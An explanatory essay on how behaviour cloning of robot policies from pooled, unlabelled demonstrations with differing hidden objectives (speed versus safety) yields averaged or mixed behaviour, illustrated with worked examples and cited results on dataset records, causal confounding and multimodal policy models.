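# How unlabelled demonstrations with mixed objectives mislead robots trained by imitation

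## Imitation learning and what demonstrations leave unsaid

Imitation learning trains a robot from examples of a task instead of hand-written rules. Usually a person, the operator, steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the camera and joint-sensor readings and the operator's commands. Each recording is called a demonstration. Engineers use many demonstrations to train a policy, a model that maps the robot's observations to its next action or to an action chunk, which is a short run of future actions predicted at once. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at the task, whether a person or a policy controlled the robot.

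*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the fairly ordinary equipment used to record one of the larger public collections of demonstrations. The operator holds the controllers of a consumer virtual-reality headset, a seven-jointed arm follows the operator's hand, and the system saves camera images, joint positions and velocities fifteen times a second.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a box across a table with a glass vase in the way. Two operators record demonstrations. One moves quickly and passes close to the vase, while the other moves slowly and keeps well away from it. Both put the box in the right place, and all their recordings carry the same written instruction, to move the box to the far side. The fast operator may have wanted to save time and the slow one to avoid hitting the vase, but the files don't include either reason.

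An objective is what a behaviour is meant to achieve, which here is mainly finishing the task, avoiding collisions or saving time. A hidden objective is the objective, or trade-off between objectives, that guided an operator but is not recorded in the data. Mixed-objective data are demonstrations of one task that were made under different hidden objectives and pooled without labels.

### What behaviour cloning optimises

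Behaviour cloning is the most direct form of imitation learning. The policy predicts an action from an observation in a demonstration, and training adjusts the policy towards the action the operator took. Many of the largest robot policies learn this way, including vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman et al., 2023) explains how one VLA, Google DeepMind's RT-2, produces movement. Its designers started with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They described each robot action with eight numbers, seven for the gripper (its position, tilt and opening) and one for ending the attempt. They divided each number's range into 256 bins and trained the model to write the bin numbers as text, so choosing a movement became the same kind of problem as choosing the next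 word.

The quantity that training drives down is the cloning loss. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, a paper on retraining VLAs with ranked trajectories, give it in a form equivalent to this:

loss = − Σ (over demonstrations) Σ (over time steps t) log π(aₜ | oₜ, q)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, q is the written instruction, aₜ is the operator's action, and π(aₜ | oₜ, q) is the probability the policy gives that action. A step adds about 0.69 to the loss if that probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training lowers the total loss by shifting probability towards what the operators did.

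The formula has no term for why an operator chose an action. When the slow operator swings wide to spare the vase, the swing is included as a series of actions to predict, just as a detour made out of habit would be. The formula also has no term for consequences, so a poor prediction receives the same penalty in open space as it does a centimetre from the glass. The instruction q gives part of the objective by naming the task, but it doesn't specify how to do it unless someone included words such as "slowly" or "keep clear of the vase".

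A cloned policy can copy how people performed a task, including pauses that nobody asked for. In *BridgeData V2*, Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) trained six learning methods on their own collection of demonstrations and noticed that three of them paused more than the others. They thought these three could accurately model the pauses in the human recordings because they can represent a wider range of action patterns.

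Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, start from a stated objective. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, where the reward is a number that scores how well the robot's behaviour serves the objective. Somebody then has to put the objective in writing, down to how many seconds a safer route is worth. Cloning skips that step, which is much of its appeal. Zhang and colleagues say standard reinforcement learning was impractical for VLAs because of the need to define a reward explicitly and the effort of gathering enough live attempts.

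### The diagnosis in GRAPE

Zhang and colleagues attribute some failures of cloned policies to the training data. Engineers fine-tune a VLA (train it further for particular robots and tasks) on sets of demonstrations that are usually uncurated. They argue that the experts who gave the demonstrations had different values in mind, such as task completion, safety and cost-efficiency, and that the data do not clearly define any of them. A policy that imitates the whole collection may therefore produce trajectories that fail to meet the demonstrators' goals. They call this behaviour collapse, a term borrowed from research on language models.

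Another complaint is distribution bias, in which a policy favours the operators, habits or settings that appear most often in its training data. If the fast operator recorded ninety demonstrations and the slow one ten, nine in ten examples would pass close to the vase, even though nobody had decided that speed mattered more than protecting it.

One part of this diagnosis, whether the data define the operators' values, can be checked in the records. The claim that operators differ in their values is plausible, but Zhang and colleagues support it by citing two dataset papers and do not measure it. They also do not test the prediction that these differences confuse the model, because their experiments compare cloned policies with versions trained further on ranked trajectories and do not vary what the original operators wanted. Their wording, that imitation "can potentially confuse the model",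 seems about as strong as the evidence allows.

### What the pooled datasets record

In *Open X-Embodiment*, one of the two papers that Zhang and colleagues cite, O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them to a common file format. The combined data cover 22 kinds of robot and more than a million trajectories. To train models on them, they chose one camera view per dataset and reduced every action to seven numbers for the gripper. They did not align the datasets' coordinate frames, and they let the numbers stand for positions in one dataset and velocities in another, so the same seven numbers can produce very different motions on different robots. Since even the physical meaning of an action varied this much, it is not surprising that nobody reconciled the operators' priorities.

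The resulting model receives correspondingly little information. DeepMind (2023), in the documentation released with the models, explains that the task reaches the model "purely through the task string", while the camera image conveys the current state of the world. A preference for keeping well clear of the vase could therefore be conveyed only in the task string.

The pool also includes data that humans did not generate. O'Neill and colleagues included QT-Opt, a grasping dataset, in their training mixture, and Khazatsky and colleagues list it among the datasets that scripts or learned policies generated. The description of demonstrators as experts with implicit values therefore applies to only part of the pool.

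The other cited paper, *BridgeData V2*, describes a single collection in more detail. Walke and colleagues set up scenes such as a toy kitchen with food, utensils and a drawer, and let data collectors perform any feasible task in them. The collectors did not have to name the task or put the objects back between attempts. Every 50 trajectories, they moved the cameras, swapped the objects and shifted the workspace. This produced 50,365 demonstrations. The team added 9,731 trajectories from a scripted pick-and-place routine that they say fails frequently.

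Crowdworkers wrote the instructions afterwards. They watched each trajectory and described the task, with particular emphasis on where any moved object ended up. For the box and the vase, they would very likely write the same sentence for both operators. TensorFlow catalogues a version of the Bridge data for training, with 28,935 episodes. It has fields for images, robot state, action, instruction and reward, along with some bookkeeping, but none for who the operator was or what the operator was trying to achieve.

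*BridgeData V2* took care to vary scenes, objects and camera angles, so "uncurated" is slightly unfair to it. But it did not try to control or record how people did the tasks.

DROID keeps a fuller record of its demonstrations. Khazatsky and colleagues had 50 people collect data at 13 institutions over twelve months, under a shared protocol. Collectors listed the tasks possible in a scene, and before each attempt the software picked one at random so that they couldn't favour the easy ones. Afterwards the collector marked the attempt as a success or failure, which gave about 76,000 successes and 16,000 failures. The stored record includes an ID for the collector, the name of the building and up to three crowdsourced instructions, but no entry for speed, care or any other priority.

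A researcher could at least use the collector ID to sort recordings by person. But according to DROID's *Exploring the Dataset*, the guide to the public release, the ID is in the metadata of the raw download, and the version prepared for training policies has no field for it. That version does have a reward field, but the reward is 1 on the final step of a demonstration, so it would be the same for the fast operator and the slow one.

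Recent practice has not changed this much. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a current VLA, describes how its developers cleaned the DROID data. They kept 74,604 successful episodes that had at least one valid instruction and no long pauses, and they rewrote the instructions. These are sensible filters for quality, but none concerns what operators were trying to do. The filter for pauses may even remove evidence of it, since an operator who stops beside the vase to judge the gap produces idle frames, as does one who stops for an unrelated reason.

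Zhang and colleagues are right about the state of the records. The files preserve a lot about how people moved. Anyone could work out from the logged positions and velocities that one operator took twice as long as another. But no field in these datasets shows whether the slower operator was protecting the vase, was tired, or had never held the controller before.

### Objective, skill and strategy

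Recordings of one task can differ for reasons unrelated to objectives, and much of the research literature is about those reasons. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) use "heterogeneity" for demonstrations that are distinct but equally good, and "suboptimality" for demonstrations that are poor relative to some reward function. Their example of heterogeneity is a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg. One person moves across the table and then down to the nut, while another moves down and then across. They don't think about the order, and both orders are equally good.

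The definition of suboptimality takes for granted that everyone is working to the same reward function. A little arithmetic shows what happens when they are not. Suppose the fast operator needs 6 seconds and has a 4% chance of hitting the vase, and the slow one needs 12 seconds and has a 1% chance. Suppose also that a person regards one collision as being as bad as λ lost seconds. The cost of a pass, in seconds, is then

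cost = time + λ × (chance of collision)

which comes to 6 + 0.04λ for the fast pass and 12 + 0.01λ for the slow one. The two are equal at λ = 200. Anyone who rates a broken vase at less than 200 seconds should pass close, and anyone who rates it higher should pass wide. Both operators can be perfectly competent. They differ in λ, and λ is the hidden objective.

The same sum also identifies differences in skill and strategy. An operator who takes 12 seconds and still has a 4% chance of a collision does worse than the fast operator at every value of λ, so the two differ in skill. If the fast operator sometimes goes to the left of the vase and sometimes to the right, with the same time and risk, the two routes have the same total at every value of λ, so they differ in strategy.

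In practice, nobody has these numbers. Time is easy to measure from a recording, but a collision risk of a few per cent hardly shows in a few dozen demonstrations. A dataset that keeps only successful attempts also omits many of the collisions that could reveal the risk. A nervous beginner might also make a slow, wide pass, so low skill can look like caution.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, divide the variation differently, by its form. They attribute differences between demonstrators to habits, skill levels and inherent randomness. They treat differences in the path through space as meaningful strategies that a policy should keep, and differences in speed along a path as noise that training should remove. They acknowledge that inserting a plug or pouring a drink needs slow phases, so they estimate a suitable speed for each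 situation rather than imposing a single one.

That rule is reasonable if the operators all wanted the same thing and differed only in their habits. In the vase example, it could fail in two ways. The slow operator's speed may be part of the precaution, so removing it as noise could discard the precaution too. The close pass would be kept as another legitimate route, even if the robot's owner would never accept it.

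Gandhi and colleagues and Shi and colleagues offer evidence about skill, habit and strategy, but neither team asked operators to pursue different aims. This matters because differences in aims need a different remedy. Engineers can discard poor demonstrations, and they can keep all the equally good strategies or only the most convenient one. When operators have different objectives, there may be no bad data to discard, and the right choice between the close pass and the wide one depends on what the robot's user wants, which the recordings do not contain.

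If one training set combines the two operators' fast and slow recordings, with the same instruction on every file, what does a policy trained on it do when it reaches the vase? Can anyone recover the intended behaviour from such data?

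## What behaviour cloning learns when the objective is hidden

With enough data, a policy trained on both operators' recordings reproduces the average of their results, in a sense that a short calculation makes exact. The formulas use z for the hidden objective, but they also hold if z is an operator's skill or habit, so most of what follows is theory about any unrecorded difference between operators. The few experiments mentioned concern habits and hidden information, not objectives.

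### The best policy without memory

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that widely used robot policies often take only the latest one or two camera frames as input, while human operators draw on what happened earlier and on "latent preferences". The simplest case to analyse is a policy with no memory, which chooses an action from the current situation s alone. For now, suppose that s contains everything physically relevant.

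Say that in some situation three quarters of the recorded actions are "inspect" and one quarter are "advance". A policy that gives the two actions exactly those probabilities has an average cloning loss of 0.56 per step. Even odds would raise the loss to 0.69, and a 95% probability of inspecting would raise it to 0.79. The loss is always lowest when the policy's probabilities match the recorded proportions, and those proportions mix the operators together:

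π(a | s) = Σ (over z) P(z | s) × π_z(a | s)

P(z | s) = p(z) d_z(s) / Σ (over z′) p(z′) d_z′(s)

Here π_z(a | s) is the probability that an operator with objective z takes action a in situation s, p(z) is that operator's share of the demonstrations, and d_z(s) is the average number of steps the operator spends in situation s per demonstration. So the best cloned policy averages the operators' action probabilities, weighting each by the probability that a recorded step in that situation came from that operator.

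In the vase example, the weights change with the arm's position. Every recorded step close to the vase belongs to the fast operator, and every step far out to the side belongs to the slow one. The policy mixes the two operators' actions only near the start, where their paths overlap. Once the arm has followed one path past that point, its position is enough to keep it on that operator's route.

Often nothing the robot observes shows which objective the demonstrator was pursuing. Consider a robot crossing a corridor of ten identical cells. In each cell it can advance at once, with a 0.02 risk of a collision, or inspect first. Each inspection has a one in three chance of giving a clear view, which reduces the risk of advancing to 0.002. Two operators each recorded half of the demonstrations. The fast operator always advances at once, while the careful operator inspects until the view is clear,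 which takes three inspections on average, and then advances. For simplicity, a collision counts against the robot but doesn't end the crossing.

Before the view clears in each cell, the fast operator contributes one step, an advance, and the careful operator contributes three inspections. The cloned policy therefore inspects with probability ¾ and advances with probability ¼ until the view clears. Each such step has a ¼ chance of a blind advance, a ¼ chance of a clear view (¾ × ⅓) and a ½ chance of changing nothing. The policy takes two of these steps on average, and half the time they end in a clear view, after which it takes one more step to advance. It averages 2.5 steps per cell, with a risk of ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.002 = 0.011. The operators take 1 and 4 steps, with risks of 0.02 and 0.002, so the cloned policy's step count and risk are both exactly halfway between theirs.

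### Why the averages carry over

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that this result holds in general, not only for these numbers. They were working on a different problem. They wanted to replace a "mixed policy", which picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it throughout, with a single memoryless policy that earns the same reward. A pool of demonstrations from several operators has the same form as a mixed policy, since each recording comes from one operator from beginning to end.

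Their proof uses the occupancy measure, a table of how many times, on average, a policy takes each action in each situation. (They give later visits less weight so that totals stay finite in endless tasks, which is unnecessary if a task always ends.) Any table that a policy produces must balance, meaning that the number of times the robot is in a situation equals the number of times it starts there plus the number of times it arrives from elsewhere. Syed and colleagues show the converse, that if a table balances, a policy that chooses actions in the table's proportions will produce that table.

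Each operator's table satisfies the balance conditions. Because these conditions are linear, the weighted average of the tables satisfies them too. A policy that chooses actions in the average table's proportions will therefore reproduce that table, and cloning learns these proportions from pooled steps. Any score that adds up over steps, such as time taken or expected collisions, is a sum over the table, so the cloned policy's expected score equals the weighted average of the operators' expected scores.

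The equality requires unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent any mixture of actions, and observations that leave out nothing relevant. The guarantee weakens quickly when the model is imperfect. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire (2010) considered policies that always pick the same action in a given situation. If such a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, its total reward over H steps falls short of the expert's by at most 2√ε × H² times the largest reward available per step. For a task of forty steps, this worst-case bound is useful only if ε is below about 1 in 6,400.

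Even under those assumptions, the cloned policy has a specific trade-off between speed and safety that neither operator chose. The engineers didn't choose it either, unless they thought about the proportions in the training set.

### When the average is a bad bargain

A compromise may be harmless or even desirable, depending on what else the robot could do. Suppose it could also creep through a cell in two steps with a risk of 0.006, which neither operator ever did. The risk is this low because slowing down a little removes most of the danger, while slowing down further removes less. If λ is again the penalty for a collision, now measured in steps, the total penalty for a cell is steps + λ × risk.

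| Policy | Steps per cell | Risk per cell | Cost if λ = 50 | Cost if λ = 200 | Cost if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast operator | 1 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 |
| Creeping throughout | 2 | 0.006 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Careful operator | 4 | 0.002 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Cloned policy | 2.5 | 0.011 | 3.05 | 4.7 | 13.5 |

The cloned policy is both slower and more dangerous than creeping, so it is worse at every value of λ. Its cost is always the mean of the two operators' costs, so it is never lower than the better operator's.

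On a graph of time against risk, the fast, creeping and careful policies lie on a curve that bows towards the origin, and the cloned policy lies on the straight line between the fast and careful ones. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the possible occupancy measures form a convex set, so a mixture of any two is also achievable. The best available curve can therefore be straight in places but can't bow away from the origin. The more the curve bends, the more the cloned policy loses by averaging. If the robot could only inspect or advance, as in the original corridor, the curve would be straight and no consistent policy would beat the cloned one on both time and risk. The creeping option is invented for illustration, but diminishing returns to care seem likely in many physical tasks.

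### What an average conceals

The occupancy result concerns totals. It says nothing about how good and bad steps combine within a run, meaning one attempt by the policy.

Suppose the robot's owner wants it never to enter a cell without a clear view. Half of the demonstrations follow this rule in all ten cells. The cloned policy, which gets a clear view in each cell with probability ½ and keeps no record of the last cell, follows it in (½)¹⁰ of its runs, or about 0.1%. Nearly every run mixes the two styles, which no operator's demonstration did. Yet the average time and number of collisions exactly match those of the demonstrations, so an engineer who checked only these averages would see nothing wrong.

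A clone can also miss deadlines that every demonstration met. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a row of n positions with a goal at each end. The demonstrator starts at a random position, picks left or right at random and keeps going, so every demonstration finishes within n steps. Three quarters of the way from the left end, three quarters of the recorded steps head right, because more demonstrations started to the left of that point than to its right. At that point, the memoryless clone therefore moves right with probability ¾, whichever way it was heading, and sometimes turns back. Its average finishing time is still about n/2 steps, the same as the demonstrator's, but for a long row about 14% of its runs miss the deadline of n steps.

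Lazzati and colleagues point out that a policy with a clock could match how often the demonstrator is in each position at each moment. Robot policies don't normally have a clock, and even with one, whole runs could differ from the demonstrator's. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* that cloning can come close to very complex demonstrations, provided that low-level controllers keep the robot stable and the model is powerful enough. Their main guarantee covers the distribution of positions and actions at each time step, and they need stronger conditions to match the actions of a run jointly. In the corridor, a policy could be careful exactly as often as the demonstrator at every moment and still almost never be careful for a whole run.

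### Training steps and distribution bias

The weights P(z | s) also define distribution bias more exactly. Part of this bias comes from how many demonstrations each operator recorded. If the fast operator had recorded ninety of every hundred crossings, the cloned policy would take 1.3 steps per cell with a risk of about 0.018.

Longer demonstrations also influence the learned policy more, because cloning usually splits recordings into separate pairs of observation and action, and a longer recording supplies more pairs. In their work on 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues note that longer tasks carry more weight for this reason. Slower operators also carry more weight. In the corridor, the careful operator recorded half of the demonstrations but supplied 80% of the training steps.

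An engineer who saw that 80% as an unfair advantage might correct it by having the training program pick a demonstration at random, with equal chances whatever its length, and then pick a step from it. Each careful step would then count for about a quarter as much as a fast one. Without a clear view, the policy would advance with probability of about 4/7 rather than 1/4. It would take about 1.6 steps per cell, with a risk of about 0.016, close to what a pool with four fast demonstrations for every careful one would produce.

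The correction that looks fairer therefore favours the fast operator. The careful operator needs most of the steps because getting a clear view means choosing to inspect several times in a row, and a single decision to advance undoes it. Counting every step equally produces the even split in results, but it isn't necessarily the right choice, since nobody may want an even split. The sampling rule sets the trade-off between speed and safety, yet it can easily be left in a training script as a technical default.

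The effect is stronger if the robot always takes its most probable action instead of choosing at random. If every step counts equally, inspecting is more likely than advancing until the view clears, so the robot would copy the careful operator in every cell. If every demonstration counts equally, advancing is more likely, so the robot would copy the fast operator in every cell, even though the recordings are the same.

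All of this assumes a policy that can represent two distinct actions in one situation, which some policies cannot do.

### Keeping to one operator's style

A policy that remembers the run so far can do better than one that mixes different demonstrators' behaviour. The first few actions in a recording provide a good deal of evidence about who made it, and the policy can lower its cloning loss by using that evidence to predict the rest.

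Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, write down the best cloned policy with memory. It again mixes the operators' action probabilities, but the weights now come from the whole history. If z affects only what operators do, and not how the world responds, their formula reduces to

P(z | history) ∝ p(z) × Π (over earlier steps t) π_z(aₜ | sₜ)

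Each past action multiplies an operator's weight by the probability that this operator would have taken it. In the corridor, the operators start with equal weight, so the policy is equally likely to inspect or advance at the first step. That one action is enough to put all the weight on one operator. Only the careful operator ever inspects, so after an inspection all the weight moves to careful behaviour and stays there. If the operators were less consistent, this would take a little longer. For example, if the careful operator inspected 90% of the time and the fast one 10%, one inspection would put 90% of the weight on careful behaviour, and a second would raise it to nearly 99%.

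The earlier actions that the policy conditions on were the operator's during training, but in use they are the policy's own, which it may have chosen by chance. This does no harm if the demonstrations differ only in preference. The policy draws its first action from the demonstrations' distribution, its second from the distribution of second actions given the first, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the distribution of whole demonstrations, so half of the policy's runs are careful in all ten cells, as in the recordings.

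Memory doesn't change the averages, however. Across many runs the robot still takes 2.5 steps per cell with a risk of 0.011, but each crossing is now either careful or fast. An owner who wants careful crossings gets them half the time and can't choose which ones will be careful.

Policies that use memory are also hard to learn. Lazzati and colleagues find that policies conditioned on a full history typically perform very poorly, which they attribute to having too little data for the huge number of possible histories. According to *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025), the data needed to reproduce the whole runs of an arbitrary expert with memory can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the task. A fixed operator style should be far easier to learn, since the policy needs to track only one fact.

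Action chunks are a simple substitute for memory, because the robot follows one plan until the chunk ends. But according to Zeng and colleagues, leading systems act for at most about half a second to a second before observing again, which is far shorter than most tasks. With short memory and frequent replanning, their simulated kitchen robot sometimes headed for one object, switched to another nearby and completed neither task. Longer memory helped in their tests, but those tests varied the demonstrators' pauses and hidden plans, not their aims.

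### When its own actions mislead a policy

The reasoning changes if z is something the operator knew about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.

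Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which in the study of causation are changes imposed from outside. An intervention can have effects but is not evidence about what came before it, so the model should learn about the hidden variable only from how the world responds.

The second example from Ortega and colleagues shows how persistent the error can be. One of five levers pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose an imitator pulls a lever and gets nothing. The failure should cut the odds that this lever is the best, relative to any other lever, by a factor of three. But if the imitator also treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull raises those odds by a factor of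 six. Overall the odds double, so a lever can look better each time it fails. In two of the three sample runs printed for this kind of imitator, it settled on a wrong lever. In all three runs where the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it came to favour the best one.

A version of the corridor example has the same structure. Suppose half of the corridors have a loose cable under the matting, which the camera can't see but the operators know about. The operators inspect until the view is clear in corridors with a cable, and advance at once in the others. Suppose also that a blind advance has a risk of 0.1 where there is a cable, and that any other advance has a risk of 0.002. Every demonstration then has a risk of 0.002 per cell. The cloned policy with memory still starts by advancing in half of its runs, whether or not there is a cable. It then keeps advancing, because in the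 recordings an early advance always meant there was no cable. It therefore advances blindly through a corridor with a cable in a quarter of its runs. Its average risk per cell is 0.0265, about thirteen times that of any demonstrator.

In this example, cloning does worse than every operator in the data, which could not happen when the operators differed only in preference. It does worse because the operators' actions depended on a fact that the policy never sees. Memory isn't the root cause, since a memoryless clone has the same average risk here, but memory does add false evidence that can outweigh real clues when they appear.

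Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who slow down because they have seen a forecast of ice. A cloned driving policy without access to the forecast could treat its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice. They expect this delusion to be large when most of the evidence about the hidden variable comes from the expert's choices, and small when most of it comes from the environment. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little harm if the observations are informative enough, so a cable in plain view of the camera would cause no problem.

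Preventing a policy from learning from its own actions fixes one case but harms the other. If z is a pure preference, the world's response contains no information about it, so such a policy would keep the two operators at even odds at every step of the corridor. It would take 1.75 steps per cell with a risk of 0.0155, and would get a clear view in all ten cells about once in a million runs. An engineer would need to know whether the careful operator preferred safety or knew about a cable, and the usual records don't include this information.

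### When the hidden variable decides what counts as success

A hidden variable can also do harm without changing anything the robot observes. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers cars filmed from above by drones. The drivers respond to the tail lights of the car in front, but the drones can't see those lights. In a simplified version, each variable takes one of two values, and the right acceleration depends on the tail light as well as on the cars' positions and speeds. The drivers always score 1, while a policy that perfectly reproduces how often they accelerate, given what the drones record, scores 0.5.

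They also give an exact condition for a single decision. If an unseen variable directly influences both the expert's action and the score, no method can guarantee the expert's performance from the recordings and the causal structure alone. If it directly influences only the action, copying the action probabilities is enough.

That condition separates two ways of judging a policy trained on mixed-objective data. If the policy is judged by one fixed standard, the hidden objective affects only the actions, and the policy achieves the operators' average. But suppose the operators worked for different customers, the fast one for a customer with λ = 50 and the careful one for a customer with λ = 1,000. By their own customers' standards, their costs were 2 and 6 per cell, an average of 4. The cloned policy has no information about whose corridor it is in, and its costs by the same two standards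 are 3.05 and 13.5, an average of about 8.3. In this sense, the complaint in *GRAPE* that a cloned policy may fail to meet the demonstrators' goals is correct even with perfect training.

Later work covers more complicated cases. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert could see from those that nobody could. A policy can partly infer what the expert saw from the history, but a disturbance that the expert didn't notice adds correlations to the data that the policy shouldn't copy. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) allows the hidden state to include the expert's beliefs and assumes that the recordings contain a noisy measurement of it. Most robot demonstrations lack such a measurement, so someone would have to collect it first.

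More recordings of the usual kind don't solve the problem in general. Ortega and colleagues point out that when an imitator departs from a recording, a trainer can't switch to another recording that begins with the imitator's action, because the hidden variable may have been different in that one. The trainer can avoid this problem if an expert is available to say what the right action would be. Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can be enough, but only with infinitely many of them, each infinitely long and visiting every combination of situation and action repeatedly. In their practical method, the robot explores, learns how the hidden variable changes the environment's responses, and uses this to estimate the variable's value in each demonstration. A robot could find the cable under the matting this way, but not that an operator cared more about safety than speed, because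 the corridor responds in the same way to both operators.

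## Averaged actions and behaviour collapse

An ideal cloned policy reproduces each demonstrated action as often as the operators took it. Real policies fall short of this, either by blending actions that should stay separate or by keeping one way of acting and losing the rest.

### When a policy can give only one answer

The simplest policies output a single action for each observation, and training minimises the squared difference between that action and the operator's. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half steer 10 cm to the right. A policy that steers straight at the obstacle is always off by 10 cm, so its mean squared error is 100 cm². A policy that always goes left is right half the time and off by 20 cm the other half, so its mean squared error is 200 cm². Training therefore produces a policy that hits the obstacle, and more demonstrations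 of the same kind would not help.

Researchers call this mode averaging. Modes are clusters of similar actions, and the policy predicts an action between them that no operator chose. This happens because the mean minimises squared error. The cloning loss has the same flaw if the policy must describe all the possible actions with a single bell curve, since the best centre for that curve is also the mean.

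If the policy is trained with absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median. If 51% of the demonstrations went left, the policy would always go 10 cm left, whereas squared error would send it 0.2 cm left of centre and into the obstacle. The choice of error measure therefore determines whether the policy averages the operators' actions or follows the majority, and an engineer could easily make that choice without thinking about the operators at all.

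Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested single-answer policies on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. The policies took the invalid average path on all four tasks and never succeeded. A single-answer policy also never succeeded on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. Another policy, which had settled on one of the two grasps, succeeded 85% of the time. Losing one behaviour did far less harm than averaging two, at least when either was acceptable.

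Those demonstrations differed in strategy, but differences in objective may produce milder conflicts. If the fast operator passes 5 cm from the vase and the careful one passes 25 cm from it on the same side, the averaged path passes 15 cm from it, which avoids a collision even though neither operator chose that distance.

### Combinations that no operator used

A policy can also take each part of an action from the demonstrations and still combine the parts badly. Suppose half of the demonstrations move at 40 cm per second and stay 20 cm from the vase, while the other half move at 10 cm per second and stay 2 cm from it. If the arm brakes at 50 cm per second squared, it needs 16 cm to stop from the higher speed and 1 cm from the lower one. Both styles leave enough room to stop, but a policy that moves at 40 cm per second and stays 2 cm from the vase does not.

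A policy that samples speed and clearance independently gets the right proportions of each. But a quarter of the time it is both fast and close, moving at 40 cm per second with 2 cm of clearance. Averaging would be safer, since an arm moving at 25 cm per second with 11 cm of clearance can stop in just over 6 cm. An engineer who checked speed and clearance separately against the demonstrations would find nothing wrong with the independent policy.

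### Models that keep several actions apart

Discrete action tokens, such as RT-2's, avoid averaging because each bin has its own probability. The bins for left and right can each have 50%, and the bins between them 0%. If the model predicts an action's numbers one after another, it can also preserve which values go together, since a high speed can make a wide clearance more likely. Predicting all the numbers at once and independently saves time but loses that link.

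A Gaussian mixture uses several bell curves, each with its own centre and weight, so one can sit on each side of the obstacle. Each curve covers the whole action, which keeps speed and clearance together. With too few curves, the mixture still averages different behaviours.

Latent-variable policies add a code that records, during training, which version of an action the operator took. When the robot runs, the policy draws a code at random. Datres and colleagues prove that this method preserves the different versions, or modes, only if the code carries enough information about the action, and that a common training penalty can remove that information. ACT, a widely used chunking policy, sets the strength of that penalty to 10 by default, a value that Datres and colleagues say is likely to produce policies with one mode.

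Diffusion policies start from random noise and turn it into an action through a series of small corrections. Flow matching is closely related, with a learned flow that carries the noise to an action. To train a diffusion policy, the computer adds noise to a demonstrated action and the model learns to recover the original, once more with squared error. Averaging does little harm in the early corrections because later ones can undo it. In the obstacle example, if x is the noisy position in centimetres to the right of centre and σ is the size of the noise, the best guess at the original action is

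10 × tanh(10x / σ²)

When x = 5 and σ = 20, the guess is 1.2 cm to the right, close to the average of the two routes. When σ falls to 5, the same x gives a guess of 9.6 cm to the right. The corrections therefore end near one of the two routes, and the initial noise largely determines which.

This approach has a limit, because if nearby noise values must lead to nearby actions, some noise values will produce actions between the modes. Datres and colleagues show that a smoother mapping can cover fewer well-separated modes, and that covering many requires either very sharp transitions or a region of invalid actions. In their tests on the two tasks with 16 routes, policies that could produce nearly all the routes succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts.

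*Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) compared several of these models on one task. A simulated arm had to get past six obstacles by any of 24 routes, and people recorded four demonstrations of each route. The diversity score below is 0 if all successful runs take the same route and 1 if they use all 24 equally.

| Model | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
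| Gaussian mixture, trained by backpropagation | 20.0% | 0.00 |
| Gaussian mixture, trained by expectation-maximisation | 67.5% | 0.90 |
| Discretised actions (Behavior Transformer) | 50.4% | 0.84 |
| Diffusion | 71.9% | 0.64 |
| Latent-variable policy | 85.3% | 0.47 |
| Information Maximizing Curriculum | 85.5% | 0.93 |

The two Gaussian mixtures differ mainly in their training, so being able to represent several actions is not enough. The curriculum's lead shrank on a block-pushing task, where it succeeded 52.1% of the time against 51.6% for diffusion, and diffusion's behaviour was more diverse.

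The curriculum counters averaging by letting a limited model ignore data it cannot fit. It weights each recorded step in proportion to the policy's probability of the recorded action, raised to the power 1/η, where η controls how selective the weighting is. It then refits the policy to the weighted data and repeats. Suppose a policy with one bell curve of width 5 cm starts by chance 1 cm to the left of the obstacle's centre, and η is 1. The left-hand demonstrations get 69% of the weight, which moves the prediction to 3.8 cm left. The next two rounds move it to 9.1 cm and then 10.0 cm. If the policy had started 1 cm to the right, it would have ended on the right.

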